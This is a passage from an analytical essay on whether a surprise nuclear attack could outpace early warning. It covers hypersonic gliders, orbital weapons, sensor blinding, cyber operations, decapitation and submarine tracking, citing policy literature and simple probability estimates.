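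A glider flies too low for distant radars to detect. At a height of 40 kilometres, it comes over a radar's horizon only about 700 kilometres away, and at 3 kilometres a second it covers that distance in about four minutes. A government that trusts its satellites would lose little warning time, but one that waits for radar confirmation would get that too late to launch anything. Russia would have the most to fear, because it might get only those four minutes of warning if its satellites missed the launch.

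### Weapons that are hard to see but slow

Cruise missiles and stealth bombers are slower than ballistic missiles but harder to detect. A cruise missile flying 50 metres above flat ground stays below the horizon of a ground-level radar until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 850 kilometres an hour, it covers that distance in less than two minutes, which is less warning than any ballistic missile gives.

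A faster weapon generally arrives sooner but is also more visible, because it heats up more. According to Wright and Tracy, the rate of heating rises roughly with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed multiplies it by about eight. In Tracy and Wright's simulation, the glider became too dim for the newer American satellites only when it had slowed to about Mach 5. Pimpale writes that no current warning system can detect a cruise missile's heat from space, even though some cruise missiles are hypersonic. That is reasonable for slow missiles but doubtful for hypersonic ones, although they are smaller than the glider and might be harder to detect.

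A slow missile, meanwhile, has to survive a long flight without anyone noticing it. It needs about two hours and 20 minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres. To arrive with ICBMs that take half an hour, it must leave nearly two hours before they do. During that time a radar operator, a pilot or someone on the ground may notice it, or it may crash. Suppose each missile has a one percent chance of giving itself away, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices any of 200 missiles is then:

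0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

With 1,000 missiles, the chance that all of them go undetected falls to about one in 23,000. The chances would not be independent, since one gap in radar coverage could hide a whole group and one well-placed radar could reveal it. A single strange object would probably not convince a president that a nuclear war had begun. But with an hour or more of warning, commanders could start moving bombers, trucks and submarines to safety even if the president was not convinced, so one early detection could spoil the attack on many other targets.

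Bombers have the same problem and are easier to find. Pimpale notes that low-frequency radars have made stealth aircraft more visible, and that American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 only after Iranian air defenses had suffered serious damage. Attacking a nuclear power's air defenses first would itself warn of an attack. Pimpale thinks bombers would more plausibly stay near the coast and fire cruise missiles from there. Those missiles could threaten a coastal base but would take hours to reach inland silos.

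### Weapons in orbit

The Soviet Union designed a fractional orbital bombardment system to approach the United States over Antarctica. A large missile put the warhead into low orbit, and a braking rocket brought it down before it had circled the Earth once. The Soviet Union kept 18 of these missiles in silos until the early 1980s.

An orbiting warhead at a height of 200 kilometres covers about 7.5 kilometres of ground a second. A direct route of 9,000 kilometres would take about 20 minutes, plus the time to reach orbit. The long way round is 31,000 kilometres and takes about 69 minutes. A radar beside the target would detect the warhead about 1,600 kilometres away, three and a half minutes before it arrived.

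Avoiding the northern radars made much less sense after 1970, when the first of a new series of American satellites began monitoring for launches. These satellites could give more than an hour's notice. An attacker might pass off one launch as a civilian satellite, but not hundreds. The Soviet warheads were also too inaccurate to be much use against silos.

In July 2021 China tested a rocket that carried a hypersonic glider most of the way around the world. The glider then returned to China. According to the Pentagon, the flight covered about 40,000 kilometres and took more than 100 minutes. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. A glider can steer towards its target at the end of its flight, which an ordinary orbital warhead cannot do, and it can make its landing point hard for the defender to predict. But a 100-minute flight does not help an attacker who has only minutes to strike.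 A glider on a shorter route would arrive sooner, though not as soon as a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

A weapon already in orbit would avoid the launch warning. Pimpale considers this one of the most decisive ways to defeat early warning, and imagines an attacker disguising the weapons as something harmless, such as data centers in space. Pimpale thinks the plan would work only in secret and would be extremely dangerous if discovered.

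It would also be expensive, because satellites in low orbit do not stay over their targets. A weapon that could reach anything within 2,000 kilometres of the point below it would cover about 2.4 percent of the Earth's surface. If the weapons were spread evenly, only about one in 40 would be in range of a given target at any moment, so having 1,000 in range would require about 40,000 in orbit. Better-chosen orbits would reduce that number, but the weapons would still take several minutes to come down, and satellites might detect their braking rockets.

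The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The US government accepted that year that a fractional orbital weapon, whose warhead comes down before completing an orbit, would not break the treaty. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have banned fractional orbital weapons but never came into force. START I banned them for the United States and Russia until it expired in 2009, but China was not a party. No treaty now clearly forbids them.

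### Which targets could be hit in time?

For each target, the table compares the time the quickest suitable weapon takes to arrive with the time the target needs to respond. The silo figures assume that the weapon is about as accurate as the Trident II and that the American chain of command acts as quickly as in the fastest case from the previous section.

| Target | Time to arrive | Time the target needs | Could the attacker hit it in time? |
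|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers off alert, trucks in garrison, submarines in port | 7 to 10 minutes | Longer than that, often hours | Yes, if nothing alerts them earlier |
| Alert bombers | 7 to 10 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes for the first to take off | Some, mainly near the coast |
| Missiles in silos | 12 to 17 minutes, plus up to 7 for the last missiles fired | 12.5 minutes plus the time to decide | Only some, unless leaders hesitate |
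| Submarines at sea, dispersed trucks | Depends on finding them | No need to react at once | Speed alone does not help |

The outcome is least certain for missiles in silos. Those in silos hit at minute 12 are lost, but if the attacking submarines need four to seven minutes to finish firing, the last silos would be hit at minute 16 to 19. The president would then have between 3.5 and 6.5 minutes to decide and still save some of the missiles. A president who waited for radar confirmation and a full briefing would still be too late to save any.

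## What if the attack begins with satellites, radars and command posts?

An attacker who cannot hit every silo in time might try to slow the victim's reply by attacking its sensors, which strategists call blinding, or its leaders, which they call decapitation. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys a large fraction of American nuclear forces, but they point out that the number of key command targets is small.

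A former American official writes in the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that the command system must detect and identify an attack, bring the president and advisers together, send an authenticated order, and keep control of the forces that survive. An attacker who disrupted detection, the conference or the order for a quarter of an hour might hit most of the silo missiles before they could be launched. But submarines can wait, so to prevent all retaliation the attacker would also have to stop anyone from regaining control of them, perhaps for months.

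That is a large job, given the number of American systems. The estimate given earlier was 250. The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 in 2024, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 150. The counts probably differ in what they include, since Shanahan says the Air Force alone has more than 100.

Having many parts makes the system harder to destroy but gives an attacker more places to interfere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) warns that states have gained new ways to disrupt the flow of information since the Cold War, and that more states are willing to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) says that replacing analogue equipment with digital should make the system faster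 and more resilient, but also creates new weaknesses.

### Silence is a warning too

The main objection to starting with the sensors is Ball's point that losing them all together would itself be a warning. How strongly their owner should suspect an attack depends on what else could explain the loss:

odds of an attack = chance of an attack that day ÷ chance that something else causes the same losses that day

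Suppose that each sensor fails without explanation on one day in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. Suppose also that the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in 1,000 on a day of severe crisis, and that any attack would hit the sensors first.

| Sensors lost on the same day | Odds of an attack, ordinary day | Odds of an attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
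| One | 1 to 1,000 | Even |
| Two | Even | 1,000 to 1 |
| Three | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Losing one satellite on a quiet day means very little, but an attacker who wants to blind the victim has to destroy several sensors, and losing three together is alarming on any day.

Losing several sensors at once is strong evidence of an attack only if they would otherwise fail independently, and they may not. In 1967, according to Pimpale, a solar flare temporarily disabled the American early warning radars, and leaders at first took it for Soviet jamming. Because the failures had a single natural cause, they were much weaker evidence of an attack than they seemed. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might wait for a solar storm to use as cover, but notes that the storm would also hamper the attacker's own missile defenses.

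The remaining question, which Leitenberg raised, is how a government should respond. Launching ICBMs just because warning data had stopped arriving would be reckless. But the government could move its bombers, missile trucks, submarines and leaders, and bring them back if the cause turned out to be a fault. Blinding the warning system therefore protects the attacker mainly from silo missiles, and it may alert the forces and leaders that can move.

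Such an attack could work quite well against the silo missiles. Wright and Fetter report that under current American doctrine a president may launch them on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. If so, disabling either kind of sensor would rule out launch on warning, unless the president set the doctrine aside. Launch after attack would still be possible, because the United States also has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, including some on its GPS satellites.

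### How quick and how visible?

A rocket on the most economical path to the large American warning satellites, in geosynchronous orbit, follows half of an ellipse, which takes:

time = π × √(a³ ÷ μ)

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, about 24,400 kilometres, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². The answer is about 5.3 hours. Even a rocket travelling fast enough to escape the Earth would need about 1.7 hours.

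Warning satellites would detect a rocket launched against them within about a minute. To disable the satellites before launching its first ICBM, the attacker would have to launch these rockets hours earlier. The victim might at first mistake one of them for the launch of an ordinary communications satellite. Several rockets heading for warning satellites would be hard to explain, and the victim would still have time to get its bombers and submarines away.

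Pimpale thinks a weapon already close to a satellite, in a similar orbit, might destroy it with very little warning, although the victim could work out who had done it. A laser could also act almost instantly. The attacker would still need a weapon near every important satellite, perhaps for months beforehand, and other countries track what moves around in that orbit.

The usual answer is to have more satellites. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, quote General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread over 400. Pimpale counts 11 American military communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit today. If each attack on a satellite had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them would be:

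11 satellites: 0.95¹¹ ≈ 57 percent

400 satellites: 0.95⁴⁰⁰ ≈ one in a billion

An attacker would have to destroy a great many of the 400, though not all, to cause serious trouble, and the victim would notice well before the attack was over.

Radars are easier to attack because they are large, fragile and fixed to the ground. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could disrupt every means of communicating with submarines, and could probably cut off mobile launchers too by destroying communications satellites. Silos are harder to isolate because cables can run to them underground, and a government can cheaply lay more. Pimpale recommends a 2024 study by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment on how well command systems would survive.

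This is awkward for the attacker because the links to the silo missiles, which must launch within minutes, are the hardest to cut. The links to submarines are easier to cut, but submarine crews can wait.

| Target | Time for an attack to arrive | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| High-orbit satellites, attacked by rocket | About 2 to 5 hours | The launch almost at once, its purpose later |
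| High-orbit satellites, attacked from nearby in orbit | Minutes or less | Perhaps the weapon's earlier approach, then a lost signal |
| Radars | 7 to 15 minutes by submarine missile, hours by drone or cruise missile | The missile launch, or possibly nothing until the drone hits |
| Communications | Immediate for jamming, otherwise as for radars | Missing messages |
| Leaders | 7 to 15 minutes by submarine missile, possibly less from orbit | The missile launch, or a few minutes' notice of a weapon leaving orbit |

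### What governments have threatened

Both the United States and Russia have said that even a non-nuclear attack on these systems could bring a nuclear response. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* kept the existing rule that the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", but widened what might count as extreme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the new wording covered significant non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities".

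Later administrations have kept the policy. Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that the 2022 review also left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear strategic attacks, and that Pentagon officials confirmed in 2026 that declaratory policy would not change. One of them, Elbridge Colby, had told senators in March that there would be no formal new review and that the first Trump administration's policy was "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

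Russia's nuclear doctrine has a similar clause. One of its conditions for nuclear use is an attack on critical government or military sites whose disruption "would undermine the nuclear forces' retaliatory actions", according to a translation that the Australian Citizens Party reprinted in 2024. The November 2024 revision kept this condition.

Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, agreed that the vulnerability of American command systems was a serious problem but thought a nuclear threat was the wrong solution. It is hard to imagine a president starting a nuclear war over one damaged satellite. The threat is more believable against an attack on many sensors at once, but the victim of such an attack would be considering nuclear retaliation even without having threatened it.

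### Entanglement

The same satellite or radar often serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Specialists call this entanglement, a term they also use for missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and bases that house both kinds of force. Acton (2018) warned in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting.

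American warning satellites also detect conventional missiles and help defenses intercept them. An enemy whose conventional missiles kept getting shot down would have a good reason to attack the satellites, even if it had no nuclear plans.

Acton described two ways such an attack could lead to unintended nuclear war. In a "misinterpreted warning", the victim takes an attack made for conventional reasons as preparation for a nuclear one. In a "damage-limitation window", even if the victim reads the attack correctly, it fears losing the sensors it would need to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear, and feels pressure to act while it still has them. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) stressed that attacks on shared systems weaken nuclear command whatever the attacker intended.

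An Atlantic Council (2021) paper by Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa questioned whether entanglement is as dangerous as these theories suggest. A good reason for doubt is that a leader unsure what an attack means has a great deal to lose by answering it with nuclear weapons. Most of the debate has been American, so the Carnegie Endowment commissioned teams from Russia and China to examine the problem. How Russian or Chinese leaders would interpret an attack matters at least as much as how American leaders expect them to.

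### The drone strikes of 2024

The Ukrainian drone attacks of May 2024 on the Russian radars at Armavir and Orsk are a real case to compare with these theories. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* published a satellite image of the damage at Armavir and described the attack as probably the first of its kind. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that American officials feared Russia would see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent, and that Washington raised its concerns with Ukraine.

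The strikes arguably met the condition in Russia's doctrine, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. RFE/RL noted soon afterwards that neither government had yet commented on Armavir. In June, Acton wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that Moscow was probably embarrassed that Ukraine had hit such a sensitive target.

So a clause that permits nuclear use does not make it automatic, and a state can lose part of its warning system without concluding that a disarming strike has begun. The odds formula helps explain why. Ukraine had been attacking targets inside Russia for months, so the damage had an obvious explanation unrelated to nuclear war. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The same was true in June 2025, when Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack Russian airfields, including some with nuclear-capable bombers. Russia again did not respond with nuclear weapons.

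This is weak evidence about an attack by a nuclear power. Russia lost the use of at most a few radars, and most of its network kept working. Acton worried about what would happen if Moscow believed Ukraine had acted on Washington's behalf to put the United States in a better position to fight a nuclear war. He was sure this was false, but he wasn't sure Russia knew it.

An attacker could avoid the alarm that a sudden loss of sensors would raise by wearing them down during a conventional war, when each loss would have a non-nuclear explanation. But a nuclear power fighting another nuclear power would probably already have its submarines at sea and its mobile missile launchers dispersed. The victim would see less, but the attacker would have lost most of the fixed targets that make a surprise attack attractive.

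### Cyber operations

A cyber operation might avoid alerting the defender at all. Operators would notice the loss of a radar, but a computer that kept showing an empty sky would not alarm them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such operations could disable early warning or disrupt orders, but that it is very uncertain how well they would work.

An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model, whose accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about some of the most secret systems in the world. A government can fire a test missile many times and count the failures, but it has no comparable way to learn whether its malware has a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of working.

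The attacker would probably also need to gain access long before the strike and keep it. Suppose the defender has a 2 percent chance of finding the intruder in any month. Over two years, the chance of discovery is:

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38 percent

A defender who found an intruder in its networks could close the security gap and might also put its forces on alert. Nuclear command networks often have no internet connection, which makes access harder but not impossible. Pimpale points out that the Stuxnet virus got into isolated computers.

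To be convincing, a deception would also have to be consistent across command posts. Mismatched missile counts helped expose the false alarm of June 1980, and an attempt to hide a real attack might fail in the same way if one command post's screens were empty while another's showed missiles rising. States deliberately run separate networks with different software, so an operation that works on one may not work on another.

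Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations might give the rest of the attack more time. That seems to be the most an attacker could plan on. The victim could lose many of its silo missiles in a few minutes of confusion, but malware cannot destroy a submarine, and the crew would still have its missiles afterward. AI may improve both cyberattacks and the defenses against them.

### Killing the leaders

An attack on the leaders needs far fewer weapons than an attack on the forces, so it could use methods that would not work on a larger scale. Wright and Fetter examine one, a nuclear weapon launched into orbit on what looks like an ordinary satellite rocket. The victim would see the launch but might not recognize it as an attack until the weapon fired its engine to come down, less than ten minutes before the explosion. Wright and Fetter think the victim would still have time to retaliate if the same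 weapon were launched openly on a missile.

Pimpale imagines a heavy rocket carrying hundreds of disguised warheads, enough to attack much more than the leadership. Wright and Fetter's calculations make that look doubtful, because every warhead needs its own push out of orbit and the fuel required rises steeply for targets far to either side of the rocket's path.

Even a small attack disguised as a space launch would be hard to arrange at a few hours' notice, because governments usually announce launches two or three days in advance. The warheads would also come down in conditions their designers may not have tested them for, and other countries would probably detect such a test.

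Wright and Fetter conclude that an attacker would take such a risk only in a desperate crisis, if it believed an American nuclear strike was coming anyway. But by then the United States might already have moved a presidential successor to a safe place, as it reportedly does when the president addresses Congress. Decapitation is therefore most likely to work outside a crisis, when an attacker has little reason to try it. Wright and Fetter suggest preparing such a successor in advance, with a briefing on the options for retaliation, and making sure potential attackers believe in the arrangement.

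Deep bunkers and airborne command posts offer leaders some protection too. Lalwani says some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale thinks that more powerful weapons designed to burrow into the ground could destroy them. But existing designs are so heavy that only bombers can carry them, and a bomber would arrive hours after the leaders had gone inside.

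Pimpale also gives two reasons why an attacker might prefer to leave the leaders alive. A nuclear explosion in a capital would kill far more civilians than an attack on remote silos, and it would kill the people who could surrender. A president who had lost most of the country's weapons but few of its cities might choose to negotiate, and an attacker would presumably want someone left to negotiate with.

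### Who retaliates if the leaders are dead?

Britain has prepared for this possibility by having its submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, known as a letter of last resort. If the captain concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, the crew opens the letter, which may order retaliation. An attacker cannot know its contents. Killing the prime minister would not cancel any order in it, and cutting communications with the submarine might help persuade the captain to open the letter.

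The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which reportedly still works. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically if the national leadership was destroyed. Pimpale disagrees and says it passed the decision whether to launch to officers in a bunker. According to a retired Soviet general, planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but thought it too likely to start a war by accident. Pimpale's version seems more reliable because it draws on the account of someone involved.

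War on the Rocks traces the case for automating retaliation to the strategist Thomas Schelling. If retaliation is certain, an enemy gains nothing by testing the victim's nerve. But the enemy has to know about the system and believe in it, and a fault could be catastrophic. Keeping officers in charge reduces that danger but makes retaliation less certain. It also suited the Soviet preference for riding out an attack, since leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths have less need to launch on warning.

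If the US president is killed or unable to act, the authority to use nuclear weapons passes to a lawful successor. Earlier presidents also gave some military commanders this authority in advance, but the details are secret, as is whether any such arrangement exists now. China has not disclosed any procedure for transferring the authority. Delegation makes killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but it also puts more people in a position to start a nuclear war.

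### Would decapitation add ten minutes?

Pimpale's very rough guess is that the transfer of authority would take 5 to 15 minutes and that decapitation would add about ten minutes to the victim's response. Elsewhere in the same essay, Pimpale gives "tens of minutes at a minimum" and says the transfer would probably take longer than 30 minutes. No government has published a figure.

The difference matters in the mixed attack described earlier, in which submarine missiles hit the capital at minute 12 and ICBMs reach the silos at minute 30. Someone has to give the launch order for the silo missiles by minute 23, which is 11 minutes after the leaders die.

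| Time to transfer authority | Time the successor has to decide |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | None, 4 minutes too late |
| 30 minutes | None, 19 minutes too late |

If the attacker used only submarine missiles, and the last of them reached the silos at minute 19, the order would have to go out by minute 12. If the capital were hit between minutes 7 and 10, two to five minutes would remain, so even the shortest transfer in Pimpale's range would use up all of that time.

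But the delay might be much shorter than ten minutes. In a crisis, a successor might already be on the line with the commanders. Pimpale also notes that the successor could spend part of the delay studying the attack and choosing a response, which somebody would have to do anyway. The successor would already know that the attack was real. And the president might have given the order before the capital was hit.

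The delay could also be much longer. If several people survived and none of them knew who was in charge, the silo missiles might never get an order. Ten minutes is a reasonable figure to use in a calculation, but an attacker could not safely rely on it, and the victim could shorten the delay by rehearsing the transfer of command.

A delay of ten minutes or even a day makes little difference to a submarine already at sea unless the attacker can find and sink it in that time.

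## Would attacks on submarines and mobile launchers alert the other forces?

A submarine crew at sea can stay hidden for weeks and still retaliate, so an attacker gains little against submarines by striking within the decision window. The attacker has to know where every submarine is at the same moment and sink them all at about the time the attack on land begins, because much earlier sinkings may alert the crews of the bombers, mobile launchers and silos, and submarines left until much later may already have fired.

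*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, treats the need to strike all the forces at once as a major obstacle to a disarming strike. An attacker who knew only roughly where the submarines were would have to use warheads to cover large areas of ocean. China, which has about 600 warheads, would be least able to do this.

### Holding every boat at once

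Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why a moving submarine is so hard to find. A searcher who covers an area in strips, like someone mowing a lawn, will eventually find an object that stays still. But a submarine may move into a strip that the searcher has already covered. The chance of having found it after a time t is roughly:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t ÷ T)

T is the time one complete sweep takes. A 95 percent chance of success requires about 3T, and a 99 percent chance requires more than 4T.

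Suppose a sweep takes 30 days and eight boats are at sea. The searcher needs 90 days for a 95 percent chance of finding a particular boat, and about 150 days for a 95 percent chance of finding all eight. Meanwhile, the searcher must keep track of the boats already found. Ten hours after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium.

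A hunter can avoid the search by waiting outside the port and following each boat out, but will still lose some of them. For one boat:

share of time in contact = average trail ÷ (average trail + average gap)

The table assumes that a trail lasts 60 days on average and that the hunters lose the eight boats independently of one another.

| Average gap before finding the boat again | One boat in contact | All eight in contact | Time per year with all eight |
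|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 88% | 320 days |
| 10 days | 86% | 29% | 106 days |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.07% | 6 hours |

An attacker can choose the day, so there might be enough opportunities even in the middle row. But the rest of the attack would have to be ready on one of those days, and the attacker would have to know that all eight contacts were real. Stefanick notes that tracking software can combine false alarms into a convincing track of a submarine that isn't there. The hunters could check with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, but a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the hunters can detect it.

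The headquarters planning the strike would also need up-to-date reports from its own submerged hunters, and each report they sent could give them away.

Russia and China make the hunt more dangerous by keeping their missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions, where they can put sensors on the seabed. Suppose each of eight intruding submarines has an independent 50 percent chance of being detected before it finds its target. The chance that all eight find their targets undetected is then 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. A missile submarine can also deliberately pass over its own side's sensors to expose anyone following it. The defender may therefore get its first warning from the hunt, before the attacker has sunk anything.

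### How close the United States came

The best evidence that a navy can track many submarines at once comes from the Cold War. According to USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, American satellites could spot Soviet submarines preparing to sail, and hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed tracked them as they left. Attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels, would try to follow them for the rest of the patrol.

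Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that this effort succeeded far more often than most analysts realize and made Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much more vulnerable than the usual theory of deterrence assumes. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, went further in an interview quoted by Ford and Rosenberg (2005) in *Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*. He said of the Soviet submarines, "We could do a body count and know exactly where they were," and recalled having an attack submarine trailing those at sea.

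If Jeremiah was right, the United States could at times have met the simultaneity requirement in one ocean. But he was speaking years later, and a disarming strike would also have had to catch the boats in the Atlantic and the Arctic. The American submarines hunting them might also have suffered heavy losses. A senior American intelligence official quoted by USS Nautilus said that secret sources obtained from the late 1970s had shown "there would be more holes in our submarines than we originally thought", which forced a rewrite of the war plan. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they use words such as "likely" and "could have". Their evidence seems good enough to show that submarines can be much easier to find than their owners believe, but it doesn't show that the United States could have sunk all of them in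 the same hour.

The Soviet navy also made its submarines easier to follow in peacetime by keeping only a small part of its fleet at sea. USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* explains that most Soviet submarines waited in port, ready to sail in a crisis, while more than half of the American missile submarines were always at sea. The number of Soviet boats to follow would therefore have jumped just as war became more likely.

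The Soviet Union could not do the same to the United States. In a 1982 estimate, which Ford and Rosenberg quote, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet forces could not find American missile submarines in the open ocean or keep following one they met by chance.

Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the kind of advantage over Russian or Chinese submarines that it once had over Soviet ones. A submarine that tracks another only by listening learns the direction of a sound but not its distance, so it has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. It can't do that reliably for long unless it is both quieter and faster than the boat it is following. Russia's newer submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and China's are improving. The 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic suggests how little one modern submarine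 can hear of another.

The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in all by 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would want many of them to fight ships. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to use near home than in an enemy's waters. A 20-year forecast about secret technology is uncertain, but an attacker would need a breakthrough that worked against every submarine.

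### Would anyone notice a sinking?

A submarine on patrol receives messages but rarely sends any, because a transmission could reveal its position. If an attacker sank one quietly, the submarine's headquarters might not notice for weeks. In March 1968 the Soviet missile submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific, and the Soviet navy searched for it without success. The United States found the wreck with the help of its hydrophones.

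An underwater explosion is harder to hide because sound travels well through the sea. The loss of the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan in November 2017 illustrates what distant hydrophones can pick up and how long experts may need to interpret it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which watches for secret nuclear tests, monitors the world's oceans with just eleven stations. Two of them, at Ascension Island in the Atlantic and the Crozet Islands in the Indian Ocean, picked up a short, sharp sound produced at 13:51 GMT on 15 November, near the submarine's last known position and a few hours after its last contact.

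The public heard about the sound a week later, when the Argentine navy said on 22 November that it had just begun to analyse a new noise. The CTBTO confirmed the detection the next day, according to WTKR's *Clock ticks in search for missing Argentine submarine* (2017). The stations had sent their data to Vienna almost immediately, but the sound was much smaller than the nuclear explosions the network is designed to detect (CTBTO, 2017). Engineers had to sort through many thousands of possible signals and, in some cases, develop new methods to filter out the noise.

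Even perfect analysis would have been too slow for a missile attack. Ascension is about 6,000 kilometres from where the sound began, and Crozet about 7,800. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1.5 kilometres a second:

Ascension: 6,000 ÷ 1.5 = 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes

Crozet: 7,800 ÷ 1.5 = 5,200 seconds, or 87 minutes

If an attacker had launched its ICBMs at the moment it sank the submarine, the missiles would have landed more than half an hour before the sound reached either station.

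Experts also disagreed about how much the recording proved. Cyprus Mail's *‘Explosion’ detected near Argentine sub’s last known location* reports that an Argentine navy spokesman called the event "consistent with an explosion", while a CTBTO engineer said there was no certainty. The submarine had reported an electrical fault shortly before it vanished, and El Marplatense's *El lugar y la hora exacta de la explosión* (2017) records that the spokesman initially ruled out an attack. On 1 December the navy set off a depth charge to test the method, and the CTBTO located it to within 37 kilometres. Searchers found the wreck almost a year later, at a depth of 900 metres.

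A nuclear power would probably do better than this, because it would know roughly where its submarines were patrolling and might have hydrophones much closer to them. Sound travels 750 kilometres through seawater in about eight minutes. The CTBTO's stations are built to recognize nuclear explosions at sea, so an attack with nuclear weapons would be easier to identify than one with torpedoes.

How alarming a sinking would be also depends on how many boats were lost. Suppose a country loses a missile submarine by accident once in 20 years, or on one day in 7,300. Suppose also that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, as in the earlier example of failing sensors, and that any attack would begin with submarines. The loss of one boat is then about 140 times more likely to be an accident than an attack. Two accidents would fall on the same day only about once in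 100 million days, so the loss of two boats in a day is about 100 times more likely to be an attack than a coincidence.

An attacker might be able to sink one submarine a day early without alerting the other forces, but that would achieve very little. Sinking several early would alert them if the defender learned of the losses. An attacker who could not count on the losses going unnoticed would have to sink all the submarines within minutes of launching the missiles.

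### Sinking them one at a time

In a conventional war, the attacker could also sink each missile submarine when it is found, without having to keep track of the first while looking for the last. Each loss would also have an ordinary explanation, because submarines are sunk in conventional wars.

In the 1980s, the U.S. Maritime Strategy called for attack submarines to enter the Soviet bastions during a conventional war and destroy as many missile submarines as possible. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect such attacks.

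The political scientist Barry Posen thought that operations like these could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. His *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) examined the danger on NATO's northern flank, close to the Soviet submarine bases. His *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) argued more generally that the ordinary course of a conventional war can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, without an accident or a deliberate choice to escalate. A government losing its missile submarines one by one may come to believe that it must use the rest before it loses them too.

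In CIMSEC's *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen recalled that Soviet missile submarines were much easier to follow if tracking began when they deployed. He had feared that the US Navy would therefore press to send its attack submarines into the Barents Sea early in a crisis. That would have looked like preparation for an attack and might have caused an unnecessary war.

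Admirals defended the strategy as a deterrent. If Soviet leaders expected to lose their most secure weapons in a conventional war, they would have had another reason not to start one. Some commentators doubted that civilian leaders would have let the navy carry out the strategy.

Similar worries apply to China today. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that China might mistake operations against its attack submarines for operations against its missile submarines. Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) argues that the damage from a conventional war could reasonably lead Chinese leaders to fear that the United States was trying to disarm them, and that they might see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

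Sinking submarines gradually is also a poor way to disarm a country. If the attacker sank one a week, a fleet of eight would still have four after a month, and even the last one could carry enough warheads to devastate the attacker. The war would also give the victim weeks of strategic warning, which is also the drawback of wearing down its sensors gradually.

### Trucks that have left their garrisons

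A mobile launcher in its garrison is almost as easy to target as a bomber on the ground, and whether it escapes depends on the kind of missile attacking it. Suppose an alert crew needs ten minutes to get moving and then drives at 40 kilometres an hour. An ICBM attack gives 29 minutes of warning, so the launcher has 19 minutes on the road and gets about 13 kilometres away. A submarine missile that arrives after 12 minutes gives 11 minutes of warning, so the launcher gets less than one kilometre away. Crews not on alert would need much longer to leave. With a few hours of strategic warning, most working launchers could leave their garrisons before the attack.

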